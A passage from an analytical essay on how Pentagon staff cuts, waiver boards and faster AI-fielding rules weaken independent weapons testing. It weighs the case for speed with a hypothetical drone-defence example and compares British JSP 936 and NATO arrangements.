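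The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Some of the 92 programmes had finished their tests, some had merged or ended, and some no longer needed oversight in DOT&E's judgement. The services also have their own test organisations, so a programme that leaves the list does not necessarily go untested. Even with the shorter list, DOT&E had 3.8 programmes for each civilian post in January 2026, up from 2.1 before the staff cuts, or from 3.0 if only the 89 posts in GAO's table are counted.

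When contractor support ended, the staff also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. The office lost its senior deputy directors, whose rank was roughly equal to a two-star general's, which matters when a tester has to tell a general that a programme the general favours isn't ready.

GAO concluded that the cuts limit how broadly and deeply DOT&E can oversee weapons. The action officers went further, saying that the cuts raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. Breaking Defense put this warning in the headline of its article, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). These officers know the work best, but they have an interest in protecting their office. GAO reported a risk, but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. That is only mildly reassuring, since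 the cuts were about a year old and faults go unrecorded if nobody looks for them.

DOT&E presents the change as an adaptation to faster purchasing. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes plans to use data from every stage of a weapon's life, including the maker's own tests, and to reduce the separation between developmental and operational testing. The office still supports designed experiments and rigorous statistics. However, someone still has to check whether the maker's results apply to field conditions, and DOT&E now has fewer people to do it.

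By 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. A defence official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times. This worry is reasonable, because many harmless-looking details can reveal a lot when combined. But it does not explain why the office withdrew every report, including those that had been public for years, instead of removing the sensitive passages.

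Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports. They pointed out that the director must give Congress an unclassified version whenever the main report is restricted. Congress can therefore still learn of a failed test, but without public reports, outside researchers, journalists and allied buyers cannot easily check the findings.

### A board that can waive tests

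The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on 9 January that lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. The strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers in testing and other areas "are now treated as operational risks".

The board cannot waive the operational test that the law requires of a major programme. But many of the detailed rules for testing AI are department policy, including the 2024 manual on AI-enabled systems and Directive 3000.09, and the strategy does not exempt either document from the board's power. No public list of the board's waivers appears to exist, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has waived any tests.

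The strategy also requires the department to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. That leaves too little time for a large exercise with each model.

It also launched seven "pace-setting projects", each due to hold a first demonstration with its users within six months, by 9 July. In August, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department had missed this deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. The public record is more mixed, as the table shows.

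| Project | Purpose | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | New ways to fight with and against AI-enabled systems | Drone strike demonstration in January; second event in June |
| Agent Network | AI agents for battle management | Announced in June; no demonstration reported |
| Ender's Foundry | AI-enabled simulation | No demonstration reported |
| Open Arsenal | Faster use of technical intelligence in new weapons | No demonstration reported |
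| Project Grant | New methods of deterrence | No demonstration reported |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for all staff | In use, with more than 1.2 million users by April |
| Enterprise Agents | A standard way to build agents for office work | No demonstration reported, though staff had built over 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil |

Most of these entries come from Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* gave 22 to 26 June as the dates of the second Swarm Forge event, and Lockheed Martin says it demonstrated its swarm software there. So Swarm Forge met the deadline and GenAI.mil was already in service, but there is no public sign that the other five projects met it. They may have held private demonstrations, since the projects report to senior officials every month.

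There is little public evidence from Swarm Forge. In January a single operator commanded three types of small drone, which struck their targets almost at the same time, a defence official told DefenseScoop (2026). The targets were inflatable tanks, as in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise. The demonstration showed that different drones could work through one communication system, but not that they could find a hidden enemy. Neither event has a published hit rate.

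Under the strategy, future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Usage is easy to count, but it is weak evidence that the system's answers are right.

Autonomous systems may soon have their own testers. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. Its testers would know how units use the systems, but they would work for an organisation that also has to get those systems into service. Congress created DOT&E because it did not want to rely on testers in that position.

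Congress may change the rules again. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 has a section on an alternative test pathway, according to BillSponsor. The House Armed Services Committee's draft has sections on deploying AI models rapidly and on reporting AI incidents.

### When is waiting more dangerous?

Hegseth summed up the Pentagon's case for fielding weapons sooner in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops under attack now may be better off with an imperfect defence than waiting until next year for a perfect one, because a weapon still in testing cannot protect them.

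GAO's annual assessment provides good evidence that the Pentagon buys weapons slowly: major programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Some of the test rules are also out of date. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on test policy, including involving testers earlier and repeating tests more often during development. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, but according to Warren's letter it had carried out none by August. *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026), by Schmidt, Robert and former DOT&E director Nickolas Guertin, argues that traditional testing cannot keep up with the pace of delivery.

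But this evidence does not show that independent operational testing causes most of the delay. GAO also blames other causes, including overly prescriptive requirements and immature technology, and some of its advice would add early testing.

Officials also cite results in war. At a House hearing transcribed in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited the Maven Smart System with enabling the rapid strikes on Iran, but the speed of those strikes is not evidence that the targets were correct.

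The argument is strongest for defence against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 that directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. Approvers are to grant interim permission when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, so some testing still comes first. They must also use test results from other services, which saves time but is safe only if the conditions are similar. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The reported rules mention no such duty for approvals, which makes approval the easier choice.

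A hypothetical example shows when it is worth fielding a system quickly. Ten drones attack a base every month, and its present defence stops five. A new system would stop eight if it worked, but only three if it had a hidden fault. A test that would reveal the fault takes four months.

If the system works, waiting for the test lets through 12 more drones than fielding it at once. If it is faulty, fielding it at once lets through two more drones a month than keeping the old defence. If the base fields the system immediately and tests it at the same time, a fault lets through eight extra drones before the test reveals it, so immediate fielding is better as long as the chance of a fault is below 60 per cent. If nobody runs the test and the fault stays hidden for three years, it lets through 72 extra drones, and immediate fielding is better only if the chance of a fault is below about 14 per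 cent.

The case for speed therefore depends heavily on whether somebody keeps measuring the system's performance after fielding. People at the base would probably notice a bad defence well before three years had passed. Analysts using target-recognition software might not notice bad software, because they seldom see what it misses. The example also counts only drones, not the friendly aircraft or civilians that the new system might hit by mistake.

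The critics' best evidence is historical. The M16 showed that troops can receive a weapon with serious faults, though that case alone did not settle the argument about testing. After Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle, Congress gave DOT&E responsibility for live-fire tests in 1986. These cases support independent testing in general, but they cannot show how much harm the 2025 cuts will do.

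For AI in particular, the critics can point to understaffing in the offices meant to look for faults. GAO reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts, according to The Vanguard USA. Of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

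Kane and Chaudhry warn that the 30-day rule could defeat its own purpose, because operators may stop using a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified. Their warning is more persuasive than a general objection to speed because they support faster adoption and think many of the removed barriers should have gone sooner. Some of their evidence is weaker, such as the high rates of invented answers they cite from a 2025 benchmark, which is a poor guide to new models.

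The critics also fear that undetected faults will kill civilians, but Maven's record shows that the military may never establish whether that has happened. Neither side has published a count of lives saved by faster fielding or lost to faults that a test would have caught.

### Who signs in Britain and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main rules for military AI, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, in November 2024. They cover every use of AI in the ministry, from office software to weapons. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how it follows the rules. Teams assess a project's ethical risks, and the most serious cases go to ministers.

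JSP 936 asks teams to define how and where they will use a system, to test and document it throughout its life, and to reconsider the evidence when the system or its use changes. These requests come close to asking for an operating envelope. But JSP 936 sets no general pass mark, so a British team could satisfy the process with strong evidence or with a small trial that its superiors found persuasive.

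The British system is clearer than the American one about who is responsible for AI software too small to be a major programme. But Britain has no equivalent of DOT&E, which must by law judge operational tests and report to Congress. JSP 936 is also internal policy, so the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament.

Each NATO member decides whether its own weapons are ready. Under NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use, AI applications should have explicit, well-defined uses, and members should test them within those uses throughout each application's life. NATO or national certification procedures can supply the evidence, but the alliance cannot stop a member from fielding a system that has not met this standard. Germany's parliament has more control over the country's strike drones, because it made series orders conditional on the drones passing qualification.
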